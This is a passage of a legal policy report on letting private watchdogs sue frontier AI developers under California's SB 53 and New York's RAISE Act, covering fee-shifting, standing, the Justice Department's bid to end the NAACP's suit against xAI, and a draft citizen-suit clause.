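In *Sanitary Board of the City of Charleston v. Pruitt* (2018), a sewer authority sued under the Clean Water Act in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia to make the EPA rule on a proposed copper standard. After the EPA did so, the judge dismissed that claim and denied fees. He found that "substantially prevailing," the wording Congress added in 1987, also requires court-ordered relief. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit kept the catalyst rule in *Sierra Club v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2003) and allowed fees for groups that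 had settled before any ruling.

A polluter can't always escape fees by complying, because a claim for penalties may survive. Babich expected plaintiffs to respond to *Buckhannon* by accepting only settlements that paid their fees or became court orders. That would make cases longer and more expensive for both sides. An AI law with the Clean Water Act's wording could have the same effect. If a developer added a missing safeguard three months into a case, the watchdog would still need a judgment to recover its fees, so it would have to continue litigating over a penalty it could not keep.

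### Winning only a preliminary injunction

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the rule further in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Virginia had suspended the licenses of drivers who hadn't paid court fines. Some drivers sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before trial if the plaintiff is likely to win. Virginia then repealed the law, which ended the case. The justices voted seven to two to deny the drivers legal fees because no court had made a final ruling on their claims. Justice Jackson noted in dissent that all eleven appeals courts to consider the question had allowed fees for at least some preliminary injunctions.

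*Lackey* concerned a civil-rights statute, but courts usually read "prevailing party" the same way in other statutes, so the ruling probably applies to the Clean Water Act too.

A rule that denies fees when a case becomes moot before final judgment would fit AI cases badly. Suppose a watchdog persuades a judge to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights until it runs a promised biological-weapons test. The developer runs the test six weeks later, which leaves the court nothing to decide. The watchdog gets no fees, even though it achieved everything it wanted in the kind of case where a citizen suit is most useful.

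The majority mentioned a way for legislators to avoid this. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a person who sues for government records can recover fees if the agency makes "a voluntary or unilateral change in position." An AI law could apply similar wording to developers.

### California pays more, New York pays nothing

California rejected both *Buckhannon* and *Dague*. Section 1021.5 of its Code of Civil Procedure lets a court award fees to a successful party in any case that enforces an important public right and significantly benefits the public or a large group. Private enforcement must also have been necessary and costly enough to justify the award.

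The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004). DaimlerChrysler had advertised a pickup truck as able to tow 6,400 pounds, when it could tow only 2,000. Buyers sued on August 23, 1999, and on September 10 the company offered to buy back or replace every truck. The judge dismissed the case because the company had already offered the buyers what they wanted, but awarded their lawyers $762,830. Most of that came from multiplying a base fee (the "lodestar") of $329,620 by 2.25, partly to compensate the lawyers for the risk of not being paid.

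The California Supreme Court kept the catalyst rule but added conditions, and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply them. The lawsuit must have been a substantial cause of the change, and it must have had enough merit to succeed "by threat of victory," not because it was a nuisance. Before suing, the plaintiff must also have told the defendant what was wrong and given it a reasonable time to respond. The court still allowed bonuses for risk, but said they should usually be smaller for time spent arguing about the fees.

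In *Graham*, it was hard to establish whether the buyers' lawsuit had led to DaimlerChrysler's offer, because a district attorney and the state attorney general had both contacted the company before the buyers sued. DaimlerChrysler said its response team hadn't known about the lawsuit when it made the offer. After more than a year of argument over fees, the trial judge called the company's position "largely a transparent fabrication." AI cases would raise the same problem, because a developer that improved its safeguards while facing a private suit, a state investigation and bad press could attribute the change to any of them.

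If California added a citizen suit to SB 53, plaintiffs could probably use section 1021.5 even if the new provision didn't mention fees. The nonprofits suing five AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law could try to use section 1021.5 too. But the California Supreme Court held in *Olson v. Automobile Club* (2008) that the section doesn't cover expert witness fees. That is a serious gap for a case about what an AI model can do, so legislators would still need to write a fee clause.

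New York's highest court held in *Hooper Associates v. AGS Computers* (1989) that a winner can't collect legal fees from the loser unless a contract, statute or court rule authorizes it. The state's Equal Access to Justice Act allows some fee awards against state agencies, but not against companies. If legislators added a citizen suit to the RAISE Act without a fee clause, a watchdog group that won a case against a developer would have to pay its own lawyers.

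### The stormwater suits

*A Cottage Industry* (Jansma 2026) is the most detailed recent account of how legal fees drive litigation. It describes a few environmental groups, and even fewer law firms, that repeatedly sue over rainwater running off industrial sites in California. According to Jansma, they find targets in a public database, send notices based on templates, and count on defendants settling to avoid the cost of a defense.

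He gives figures from public settlements. A wire manufacturer paid $775,000, an auto dismantler $624,000 and a scrap-metal recycler $312,000. Universal Molding, an aluminum manufacturer, agreed to pay $325,500, which included:

- $185,500 for the plaintiff's lawyers and costs
- $100,000 for environmental projects
- $40,000 to the plaintiff, LA Waterkeeper, for monitoring compliance

Fees made up 57 percent of the money. Jansma counts hundreds of suits and more than 150 federal consent judgments since 2010, and says many other cases end in confidential settlements before anyone sues. He also questions payments to the Rose Foundation, a grant-maker that often receives the project money. In one year, the foundation gave nearly $200,000 to one group that brings such suits and $85,000 to another.

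Jansma is a lawyer at Allen Matkins who defends companies against these suits, and he ends his article by inviting companies that have received a notice to contact the firm. The settlement figures come from public documents, so his interest doesn't make them wrong. But he chose the examples, and the totals leave out what the companies spent on reducing pollution, which was presumably the purpose of the suits. He doesn't show that the companies were innocent, and he acknowledges that some facilities need the accountability. Fees are also unsurprisingly the largest item, since the plaintiff can't receive damages or penalties.

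Babich, who directed an environmental law clinic at Tulane University when he wrote his article, argues for fees, saying they help make citizen suits practical and that such suits have changed national policy. A Sierra Club lawsuit led the EPA to create its program for protecting air that is already clean, and other suits forced the agency to issue hazardous-waste rules after years of delay. Babich has an interest too, since clinics like his bring these cases. His examples are also suits against the government, so they provide little evidence about whether small manufacturers are treated fairly.

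Nobody seems to know how common abuse is. In *Graham*, the California Supreme Court said it couldn't measure abuse by plaintiffs under a catalyst rule or by defendants without one.

The business of bringing stormwater suits depends on having many defendants and plenty of public data, and frontier AI has few potential defendants and little public data. The closest equivalent would be a series of suits over late or incomplete documents, which a law firm could prepare cheaply by checking developers' websites.

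### What an AI case might cost

A suit over a missing safeguard would cost much more. The hypothetical budget below assumes that a developer released a model without the protections it had promised against helping with cyberattacks, that the case goes to trial, and that the watchdog's lawyers charge $600 an hour.

| Item | Lawyers' hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice letter and complaint | 200 | $120,000 |
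| Early motions and disputes over confidentiality | 600 | $360,000 |
| Reviewing documents and questioning witnesses | 1,000 | $600,000 |
| Trial | 700 | $420,000 |
| Technical experts, including computing for their tests | – | $350,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | $1,850,000 |

A developer that lost under the Clean Water Act's fee rule could owe the state SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation and owe the plaintiff $1.85 million in legal fees, besides its own legal bills. The fee clause would then be a bigger deterrent than the penalty, though the developer could reduce the fees by settling early.

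Suppose the lawyers pay for the experts themselves and have an even chance of winning. Their average return for each hour of work is

(½ × award − $350,000) ÷ 2,500.

| Fee rule | Award after a win | Average return per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No fee shifting | $0 | −$140 |
| Clean Water Act | $1,850,000 | $230 |
| Clean Water Act, with awards capped at $1 million | $1,000,000 | $60 |
| California's section 1021.5, no bonus | $1,500,000 | $160 |
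| California's section 1021.5, lodestar doubled for risk | $3,000,000 | $460 |

Even the most generous rule pays lawyers less than the $600 an hour they could earn from a paying client, which supports Blackmun. But Scalia's point also holds. Under the Clean Water Act's rule, a case with an 80 percent chance of winning returns $452 an hour on average and one with a 20 percent chance returns $8, so nobody would take the weaker case to trial for the money.

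Plaintiffs' lawyers might still file a bad case in the hope of a settlement. A developer facing a seven-figure defense bill could sensibly pay $200,000 to end the case early, and the lawyers might have spent only 200 hours on it. That comes to $1,000 an hour, more than they would earn on average by taking a strong case to trial. So the greatest risk of abuse comes from quick settlements, which no judge may ever see.

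### Drafting a fee clause

An AI law with citizen suits should include a catalyst rule with the conditions from *Graham*. Developers can often fix a missing safeguard faster than a court can order them to, and they shouldn't be able to avoid fees by waiting until just before judgment to fix it. To shorten arguments about causation, the law could presume that the suit caused any change that gave the plaintiff what it asked for, and let the developer, which knows why it acted, prove otherwise. The clause should also cover experts' fees.

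A general cap on fees is less attractive. As the table shows, capping awards at the maximum penalty would make a serious technical case almost worthless to lawyers, while leaving a suit over a late document as profitable as before. Capping fees at perhaps $25,000 for claims about late or missing documents would do more to prevent a business like the one Jansma describes. Judges could award more if the developer had hidden the violation or prolonged the case.

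Developers that win should recover fees only when a suit was frivolous or brought in bad faith, as in environmental law. Without that protection, a watchdog group that lost a reasonable case could owe several million dollars, and most would never sue. A developer could still recover fees from a competitor that sued mainly to delay the developer's release, because that would count as bad faith.

Settlements need the most attention. The Clean Water Act's 45-day federal review doesn't cover a private deal made before anyone files a complaint. California's Proposition 65 goes further by requiring a judge to find that the fees in a court settlement are reasonable. An AI law could adopt that requirement and also make both sides report to the attorney general any payment that follows a notice letter, even if no one sues. The attorney general could then see whether a group was collecting money from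 developers without getting them to build any safeguards.

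## Constitutional limits on private enforcement in federal and state law

In federal court, citizen suits face two constitutional objections. The first is that a plaintiff without a personal injury cannot sue. The second is that only the executive branch may enforce duties that a company owes to the public as a whole. This second objection could defeat even a plaintiff who has clearly been harmed. Judges have considered both objections in environmental cases, but never under a frontier AI law.

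### Who a broken promise injures

Federal judges may decide only "cases" and "controversies," a limit they read as requiring plaintiffs to have standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), two members of an environmental group had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return someday to see animals that American-funded projects might threaten. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, but the Supreme Court held that the members lacked standing because they had no actual plans to go back. A plaintiff must have a concrete, personal injury that is present or imminent, and Congress can't replace that requirement with a general right to see the law obeyed.

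The court applied the rule more strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. Those 1,853 could seek damages for the false label, but the other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen the label on their files. The majority gave an environmental example in which a factory in Maine illegally pollutes a neighbor's land. The neighbor can sue, but someone in Hawaii who has never been to Maine can't, even if Congress passes a statute authorizing the suit.

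An AI watchdog that notices a developer skipping a promised test usually lacks standing, like the person in Hawaii. The money it spent investigating would not change that. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about abortion pills, the Supreme Court held that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to gather information and oppose a defendant's actions.

Some other plaintiffs would have a stronger case for standing. A business that paid for a model partly because of its promised safeguards could argue that it got less than it paid for. Hugging Face could easily show that OpenAI's agents injured it in July 2026, but to get an injunction it would have to show that another attack was likely. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't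 show that officers would probably choke him again. Such companies may also have little interest in suing a developer whose products they use.

### Being denied a document

Being denied information that a statute requires to be disclosed can be an injury that gives a person standing to sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters believed that federal election law required the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying organization, to disclose its donors and political spending. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the voters had standing because they lacked this information, which would have helped them evaluate candidates. They had standing even though millions of other voters lacked the same information.

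*TransUnion* did not overrule *Akins*, but it requires that missing information have some consequence for the plaintiff. Lower courts also ask whom the disclosure was supposed to help. In *EPIC v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity* (2017), a privacy organization sued to make a federal commission publish a privacy assessment before collecting voters' data. The D.C. Circuit decided that Congress had required such assessments to protect the people whose data an agency collects, a group that did not include the organization because it was not a voter.

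Under a federal version of SB 53, a safety researcher who needed a developer's unpublished framework for her work would have a fairly good claim to standing. Her claim would be stronger if Congress stated in the law that publication is meant to let researchers, customers and the public judge a developer's precautions. Without such a statement, the developer could argue that Congress wanted publication only to make developers think harder about risk.

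Informational standing covers few of the violations that matter most. A developer that publishes its framework and then ignores it has not denied anyone a document. Incident reports are confidential under SB 53, so the public has no right to see them. Under *Steel Co.*, a developer could probably defeat a suit over a missing framework by publishing it during the notice period.

### A small share of a catastrophic risk

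A watchdog's members could argue instead that a reckless developer endangers everyone, including them. Federal courts sometimes accept a risk of future harm as an injury when a plaintiff wants an injunction. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, even though regulation would have reduced warming only slightly. "The risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real," the majority wrote. But Massachusetts was already losing coastline, and the Court gave it special treatment because it was a state.

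The most useful precedent for a private group seeking standing to sue is *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), which concerned a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate, the EPA's rule gave each person a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of getting skin cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them would probably get skin cancer because of the rule. The D.C. Circuit held that this risk was enough to give the group standing.

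The same method can be tried on an AI violation. A member's added risk of death is

added chance of a disaster × share of the population that the disaster would kill.

Suppose that skipping a biological-weapons test adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster. If the disaster would kill 1,000 of the 340 million people in the United States, each person's added risk is about 1 in 3.4 billion, which is surely too small for standing. If it would kill a tenth of the population, each person's added risk is 1 in 100,000, twice the risk in the pesticide case. The expected number of deaths in a group with 500,000 members would then be five.

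That average is misleading, however. Skin cancers happen more or less independently, so a large group can be confident that some of its members will get one. The disaster in this example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 50,000 members, and otherwise no member is harmed. A judge could therefore accept the pesticide reasoning and still reject the watchdog's claim. The plaintiff would also need evidence for the 1 in 10,000 figure, and no one has a reliable way to estimate it.

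Later decisions are less favorable to standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending," although it has also accepted a "substantial risk." The D.C. Circuit requires both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. Under those tests, a small share of a catastrophic risk would probably not establish standing on its own.

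### California's and New York's rules

Article III of the US Constitution does not bind state courts. California's constitution has no equivalent of the "cases" and "controversies" limit, so the legislature can largely decide who may sue. Proposition 65, for example, lets a person sue over missing warnings "in the public interest" without showing a personal injury. The state's unfair-competition law did too until 2004, when voters amended it to require private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Because that requirement is statutory, a different statute could omit it.

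If California legislators wanted watchdogs to enforce SB 53, they would still need to say explicitly that any person may sue in the public interest. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a job applicant sued over a defective disclosure form under a federal credit-reporting law. A state appeals court held that he needed a concrete injury, partly because it did not read that law as letting uninjured people sue on the public's behalf. Legislators should not copy the Clean Water Act's requirement of an affected interest, because that would bring the federal dispute about injury into state courts, which could otherwise avoid it.

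New York's courts are stricter. They generally require an injury, and in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. County of Suffolk* (1991), the state's highest court said that in land-use and environmental cases the plaintiff's injury must differ from the public's. It relaxed this somewhat in *Sierra Club v. Village of Painted Post* (2015), holding that a resident who heard trains from a new loading facility had standing even though many of his neighbors heard them too. Someone who fears a catastrophic AI accident as much as everyone else does would have a harder time establishing standing.

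New York's legislature can waive the requirement that plaintiffs be personally affected, at least in some cases. A provision of the State Finance Law lets any citizen taxpayer challenge illegal spending of state money, even if the spending doesn't affect them personally. A similar provision in the RAISE Act would be the obvious way to let watchdogs sue developers, though it would extend such suits from state officials to private companies.

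### If the developer moves the case

A defendant can move some state lawsuits to federal court, a step called removal. In a case under state law, the usual ground would be that the two sides are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A defendant can't remove a case on that ground in its home state, so OpenAI or Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, generally couldn't remove a case filed in California. They would have a better chance in New York. A defense based on federal law does not by itself justify removal.

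Removing a case from state to federal court would often backfire on a developer that hoped to use the federal injury rules to get it dismissed. After removal, the developer has to show that the federal court can hear the case, which means arguing that the plaintiff has standing. If the plaintiff lacks standing, federal law requires the judge to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it. A federal judge did that with a California public-interest suit in *Toxic Injuries Corp. v. Safety-Kleen* (1999).

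Removal to federal court and remand to state court could still take months, which matters if the developer is about to release a model. If the developer had no reasonable basis for removal, the federal judge can order it to pay the plaintiff's resulting costs. A developer that loses in state court can sometimes ask the US Supreme Court to review a federal question, because under *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) the judgment against it is an injury that can give it standing.

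### The government asks to end the NAACP's suit

Article II gives "the executive Power" to the president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." Critics of federal citizen suits have long argued that private enforcement takes some of this power from the president. The Court did not decide the issue in *Laidlaw*, although Justice Kennedy wrote that it raised difficult and fundamental questions.

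On June 15, 2026, the Justice Department used the argument to protect xAI. The NAACP had sued the company in April, after giving the usual notice, for running gas turbines without air permits. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes*, the United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it.

In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice sought to end the NAACP's Clean Air Act citizen suit against xAI. The Act lets the government intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time," and an intervenor gets the rights of an original party. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff can drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint, and xAI had not answered. The department therefore proposed to join as a plaintiff and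 drop the entire case with prejudice, so that the NAACP could not bring it again.

The last step is the weak one, because a plaintiff can ordinarily drop its own claims but not a co-plaintiff's. To overcome this, the department argued that Congress had made the government the primary enforcer and had given private parties only a supporting role. It also asked the judge to avoid a constitutional problem by reading the statute to give the government control.

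The constitutional argument is mainly about the penalties the NAACP sought, which were up to $124,426 per day of violation and payable to the Treasury. The U.S. Department of Justice called seeking such penalties "a quintessentially executive power," borrowing a phrase from a 2020 Supreme Court decision, and said there was no evidence that private citizens sought them at the founding. It accepted that Congress can let injured people enforce civil rights and antitrust laws, because those plaintiffs can win something for themselves, such as back pay or damages.

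The department also used the diligent-prosecution bar to support its position. If the government can stop a citizen suit only by prosecuting the violator itself, it cannot choose to leave the violator alone, a choice the department believes Article II protects.

The department's motion contains much less argument about injunctions. The department claims that the penalty provision requires a right of dismissal and that this right, once it exists, must cover the whole case. It does not contend that a private request for an injunction would violate Article II by itself. A court could therefore agree with the department about penalties and still let plaintiffs seek injunctions.

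The department attached a declaration from the Pentagon's chief AI officer, who said that xAI's Grok model had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours and that losing the turbines' power could impair future operations. But the department also argued that courts cannot review its reasons for dismissing an enforcement case, which would have allowed it to end the suit without the declaration.

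### The Tennessee sewage case

The Pacific Legal Foundation makes a similar argument for Springfield, Tennessee, which Tennessee Riverkeeper sued over its sewage. The foundation contends that only the executive branch may seek penalties owed to the government.

In practice, the Tennessee argument would restrict citizen suits more than the Justice Department's would. The Justice Department wants the power to stop a citizen suit, so most suits could proceed as long as the government didn't object. A defendant such as Springfield can't dismiss a case against itself, so it has to show that the plaintiff could never constitutionally seek the penalties. If courts agreed, even an administration that welcomed citizen suits could not authorize plaintiffs to seek penalties for the Treasury.

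xAI also took the broader position. According to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*, it argued that the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision itself violates Article II.

### Whose claim is it?

The Justice Department relied on *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a whistleblower's False Claims Act case over his objection. Steve Vladeck, a law professor, replied that the claim in a citizen suit belongs to the plaintiffs. A whistleblower under that act sues in the government's name over the government's losses, for a share of the money recovered, while the NAACP sued in its own name over pollution that its members breathe.

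Unlike the Clean Air Act, the False Claims Act expressly describes how the government can dismiss a case. The plaintiffs made this point in July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

At the founding, Congress often let private informers sue for penalties and keep part of them, and courts have relied on that history when upholding whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act. A federal AI law that gave plaintiffs a share of the penalty would therefore have stronger historical support than one that sent the full penalty to the Treasury. But the share would encourage the profit-seeking suits that sending penalties to the Treasury is supposed to prevent, and the government could argue that it should control such cases, as it does under the False Claims Act.

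Vladeck also warned that the Justice Department's theory would extend beyond pollution suits. If the president can end any private suit that Congress authorized, he could also end workers' discrimination claims and whistleblowers' retaliation claims. The department tried to avoid this result by exempting suits for "highly personalized relief." Back pay fits that exemption clearly enough, but an injunction that stops a plaintiff's neighbor from polluting her air fits less clearly.

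### Judge Brown's two rulings

Chief Judge Debra Brown ruled on the government's request on October 19. She allowed the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, to intervene but held that the Clean Air Act gave him no power to end the suit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government had originally moved in the name of the United States. In July, the Justice Department said that Zeldin also backed the motion, which *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes as correcting an apparent mistake.

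*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) reports that Brown found Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce" the act. Congress had also specified, in the diligent-prosecution bar, how the government could block such a suit, but the EPA had not sued xAI. Brown considered the national security argument irrelevant to whether the government had the power to dismiss the suit.

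Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, explains that Congress rejected an amendment in 1990 that would have let the EPA take over the penalty claims in a citizen suit and end the citizen's own. This seemed to help the NAACP, because the amendment would have been unnecessary if the EPA already had that power. But Brown gave it little weight. She said that, at most, it showed what some members of Congress believed in 1990 about a law that others had written earlier.

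On October 30 the judge rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss the case. She held that the citizen-suit provision violates neither Article II nor the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress can hand government power to private parties. Citizen plaintiffs, she wrote, sue in their own names and "seek penalties that redress harm to themselves," so they are not using the government's executive power (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She also ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources," although Mississippi's regulator had told the company they were. The ruling did not decide whether xAI had violated the Clean Air Act (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*).

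Brown's Article II ruling relies on the same precedent as the plaintiffs' standing to seek penalties. She could call the penalties a remedy for the NAACP's own harm because *Laidlaw* treats deterrence as a benefit to an injured plaintiff. The Justice Department has said it will ask a higher court to reject that part of *Laidlaw*. If the court does so, the plaintiffs will lose their standing to seek penalties, and the Article II ruling will lose its main premise.

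A watchdog enforcing a federal AI law could have trouble with both parts of this reasoning. The NAACP's members live near the turbines, but if the watchdog's members had only a general fear of dangerous AI, the government could argue that the penalty would redress no private harm and that the watchdog was doing the attorney general's job.

### The appeals and the claim against the NAACP

At an August conference, Brown said she intended to refuse the dismissal. The government appealed on September 18, before her first ruling, treating the delay in issuing an order as a refusal. xAI supported the appeal, telling the Fifth Circuit in an October 12 brief that the US military was using Grok "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict" (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026)). The Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case, and Brown later called the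 appeal premature because her conference remarks were not a ruling.

She gave the government until October 23 to file a pleading if it wanted to take part in the case. It filed a claim against the NAACP that day, asking her to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States." It also wants the NAACP to pay its costs, according to Moltzen. Brown had rejected the same theory four days earlier, so the government presumably wants a formal judgment that it can appeal.

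Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* listed no newer ruling in late November.

The Fifth Circuit could well be more sympathetic to the government than Brown was. In 2024 all of its active judges considered a citizen suit over an ExxonMobil complex in Texas, which ended in a $14.25 million penalty. Eight judges joined an opinion warning that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor. Seven saw no Article II problem, partly because the United States had supported that suit, whereas here it opposes the plaintiffs.

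The Supreme Court is even harder to predict, though the trend favors the president. Richard Lazarus, a Harvard professor, observes in Fortune that litigants who lost over Justice Scalia's dissent are returning to a court that is closer to his views now than it was in his lifetime. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the justices held that an agency enforcing a statute against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." Nicholas Almendares, a law professor at Indiana University, argues in Notice & Comment's *The Unitary Executive's Collision Course* that the Justice Department is taking the court's reasoning to its logical conclusion. However, the quoted sentence is about agencies, and a court could reasonably say that a neighbor suing over her own air is not an agency.

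Almendares and Vladeck disagree about whether Congress could stop the government from intervening in citizen suits and dismissing them. Vladeck wants Congress to amend the environmental laws to say that a right to intervene does not include a right to dismiss. Almendares doubts this would help, because a statute can't override the Constitution. The amendment would defeat the government's argument about what the Clean Air Act means. But under the current wording, a court that sides with the government can give it a veto and leave citizen suits otherwise intact. If Congress expressly forbade a veto, the same court would have to decide whether citizen suits without one are constitutional.

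### State laws have a different executive

Article II gives the president the power to enforce federal law, so it does not restrict how California enforces SB 53 or New York enforces the RAISE Act. The Justice Department might still argue that a federal law overrides a state's rules, but it could not use the president's enforcement power to claim a right to end a state citizen suit.

State constitutions also separate powers. California's makes the attorney general the state's chief law officer, so a developer could argue that private suits for state penalties intrude on that role. Employers made that argument against the state's labor-penalty law, the Private Attorneys General Act, but a state appeals court rejected their separation-of-powers challenge in *California Business & Industrial Alliance v. Becerra* (2022). The decision is a strong precedent for a citizen suit under SB 53, particularly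 if the law gave the attorney general notice and a chance to act first, as the labor law does for the state's labor agency.

New York seems to have no equally direct decision. Its constitution requires the governor to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but voters elect the attorney general separately, so no single official controls enforcement as the Justice Department says the president does. New York's False Claims Act already lets private plaintiffs sue over fraud against the government. The attorney general can take over or dismiss those cases, and a New York AI law would be constitutionally safer if it included a similar power. That power would also let the attorney general protect a favored developer, unless a judge had to approve the dismissal.

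Neither of the two constitutional objections is a serious obstacle in California, and only the injury rule is a major one in New York. Legislators mainly concerned with legal risk would therefore do better to put citizen suits in state law. A federal statute would cover the whole country, but developers would challenge it immediately.

### Which remedies would survive

Plaintiffs in these cases usually ask for an injunction, a penalty and a declaration, which is a formal ruling on whether the defendant is violating the law. The table shows how far each remedy would remain available under a federal AI law, depending on how the higher courts rule. It assumes that the plaintiff has a personal injury and the violation is continuing.

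| Possible ruling | Injunction | Declaration | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown was right on both points | Available | Available | Available |
| The government may dismiss any citizen suit | Unless the government objects | Unless the government objects | Unless the government objects |
| The government may veto only private claims for penalties | Available | Available | Unless the government objects |
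| Private parties may never seek penalties for the Treasury | Available | Available | Lost |
| Penalties paid to the Treasury do not remedy a private injury | Available | Available | Lost |
| Private parties may not enforce public duties at all | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The ruling in the second row depends on how courts read the Clean Air Act, so a federal AI law with different wording might avoid it. The ruling in the last row is the least likely, because it would threaten the many federal laws that Vladeck listed, and even the Justice Department has not asked for it. People harmed by a developer could still sue for damages after such a ruling. None of these rulings would affect a suit under state law in a state court.

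SB 53's penalty-only clause is a poor model for a federal citizen suit because injunctions would survive more of the possible rulings than penalties would. If Congress copied that clause and let private parties use it, any of the last three rulings would leave those parties with no remedy. A federal law should authorize injunctions and declarations separately from penalties, and state that the rest of the provision remains in force if a court strikes down the penalties.

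## How the rules would work together in a draft clause

A developer that receives a notice letter has to consider the waiting period, the attorney general, the penalty and the legal fees together, so the clause below combines the rules on all four. The clause is this report's illustration, not a recommendation, and nobody has proposed it. It copies the Clean Water Act's rules into SB 53 about as closely as the two laws allow.

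> (a) Notwithstanding Section 22757.15(b), any person acting in the public interest may sue a large frontier developer that the person alleges to be in violation of this chapter, including the duty to comply with its own frontier AI framework. The court may order compliance and may impose the civil penalties in Section 22757.15, payable to the General Fund.
>
> (b) No person may commence an action under this section:
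>
> (1) until 60 days after giving notice of the alleged violation to the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services and the developer; or
>
> (2) if the Attorney General has commenced and is diligently prosecuting a court action to require compliance with the same duty.
>
> (c) The plaintiff shall send the complaint to the Attorney General, who may intervene as of right. The court shall not enter a consent judgment until 45 days after the Attorney General receives the proposed text.
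>
> (d) In issuing a final order, the court may award litigation costs, including reasonable attorney and expert witness fees, to a prevailing or substantially prevailing party.
>
> (e) This section does not restrict any other right or remedy under statute or common law.

Unlike the federal model, subdivision (a) lets any person sue in the public interest, because California can allow suits by people who have not been injured themselves. The clause has no exception allowing immediate suits, since the exceptions in the U.S. Code concern toxic pollutants and new pollution sources, which have no counterpart in SB 53. It also omits the right to join a government case, which section 505 gives only in federal court.

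Even a close copy would have side effects. A watchdog could get an injunction, which SB 53 does not offer the attorney general, so legislators would presumably give the attorney general the same power. The words "this chapter" also cover more than frameworks. Under SB 53, developers can meet their incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the Office of Emergency Services has designated, but falling short of that standard violates SB 53. Private parties could therefore enforce federal guidance in state court. Some developers would have an unusual defense, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

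### What would change for the RAISE Act

New York legislators would have to alter the clause in several ways to fit the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act:

- The clause would have to override section 1427, which denies a private right of action.
- Notice would go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services as well as to the attorney general. Large developers pay that office's running costs, so they would be funding the staff who read complaints about them.
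- The office can adopt rules and add reporting duties, so the clause should cover breaches of those rules too.
- Incident reports would be late after 72 hours instead of 15 days.
- The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The clause should specify whether a violation that a private plaintiff proves counts as the first.
- A plaintiff would have to allege that someone developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in New York.
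- The fee provision would be essential, because New York has no general law that makes companies pay the fees of public-interest plaintiffs.

New York's framework requirements are worded more strictly than California's, although Morrison Foerster describes the two as identical. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Since New York also penalizes failure to publish a compliant document, a private plaintiff could argue that a vague framework is itself a violation. The developer could end that violation by writing a clearer framework during the notice period, which would be a good result.

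### An incident report filed a month late

Suppose a large developer discovers a critical safety incident on May 1 and reports it on June 15, thirty days after California's deadline. A watchdog with a source inside the company mails its notice on May 17, the first day the report is late. The watchdog can't sue until July 16, a month after the developer files the report.

No private party could sue unless more late reports were likely, as *Gwaltney* requires. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the state, and the watchdog would have to pay for its own letter. Under New York's deadline, the report would be 42 days late, but the delay would still end before the notice period did.

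In this example the watchdog knew everything and acted immediately. Under the draft clause, any violation that lasts less than sixty days will end before a private party can sue, however serious it is. Even a developer that has forgotten to report for months can usually avoid a suit by reporting after it receives notice, because a report takes little work. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer can add details later in an amended report.

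An employee who reports a violation to a watchdog group would also be taking a risk. SB 53 protects safety employees who report violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it does not cover reports to watchdog groups.

### A model released without a promised safeguard

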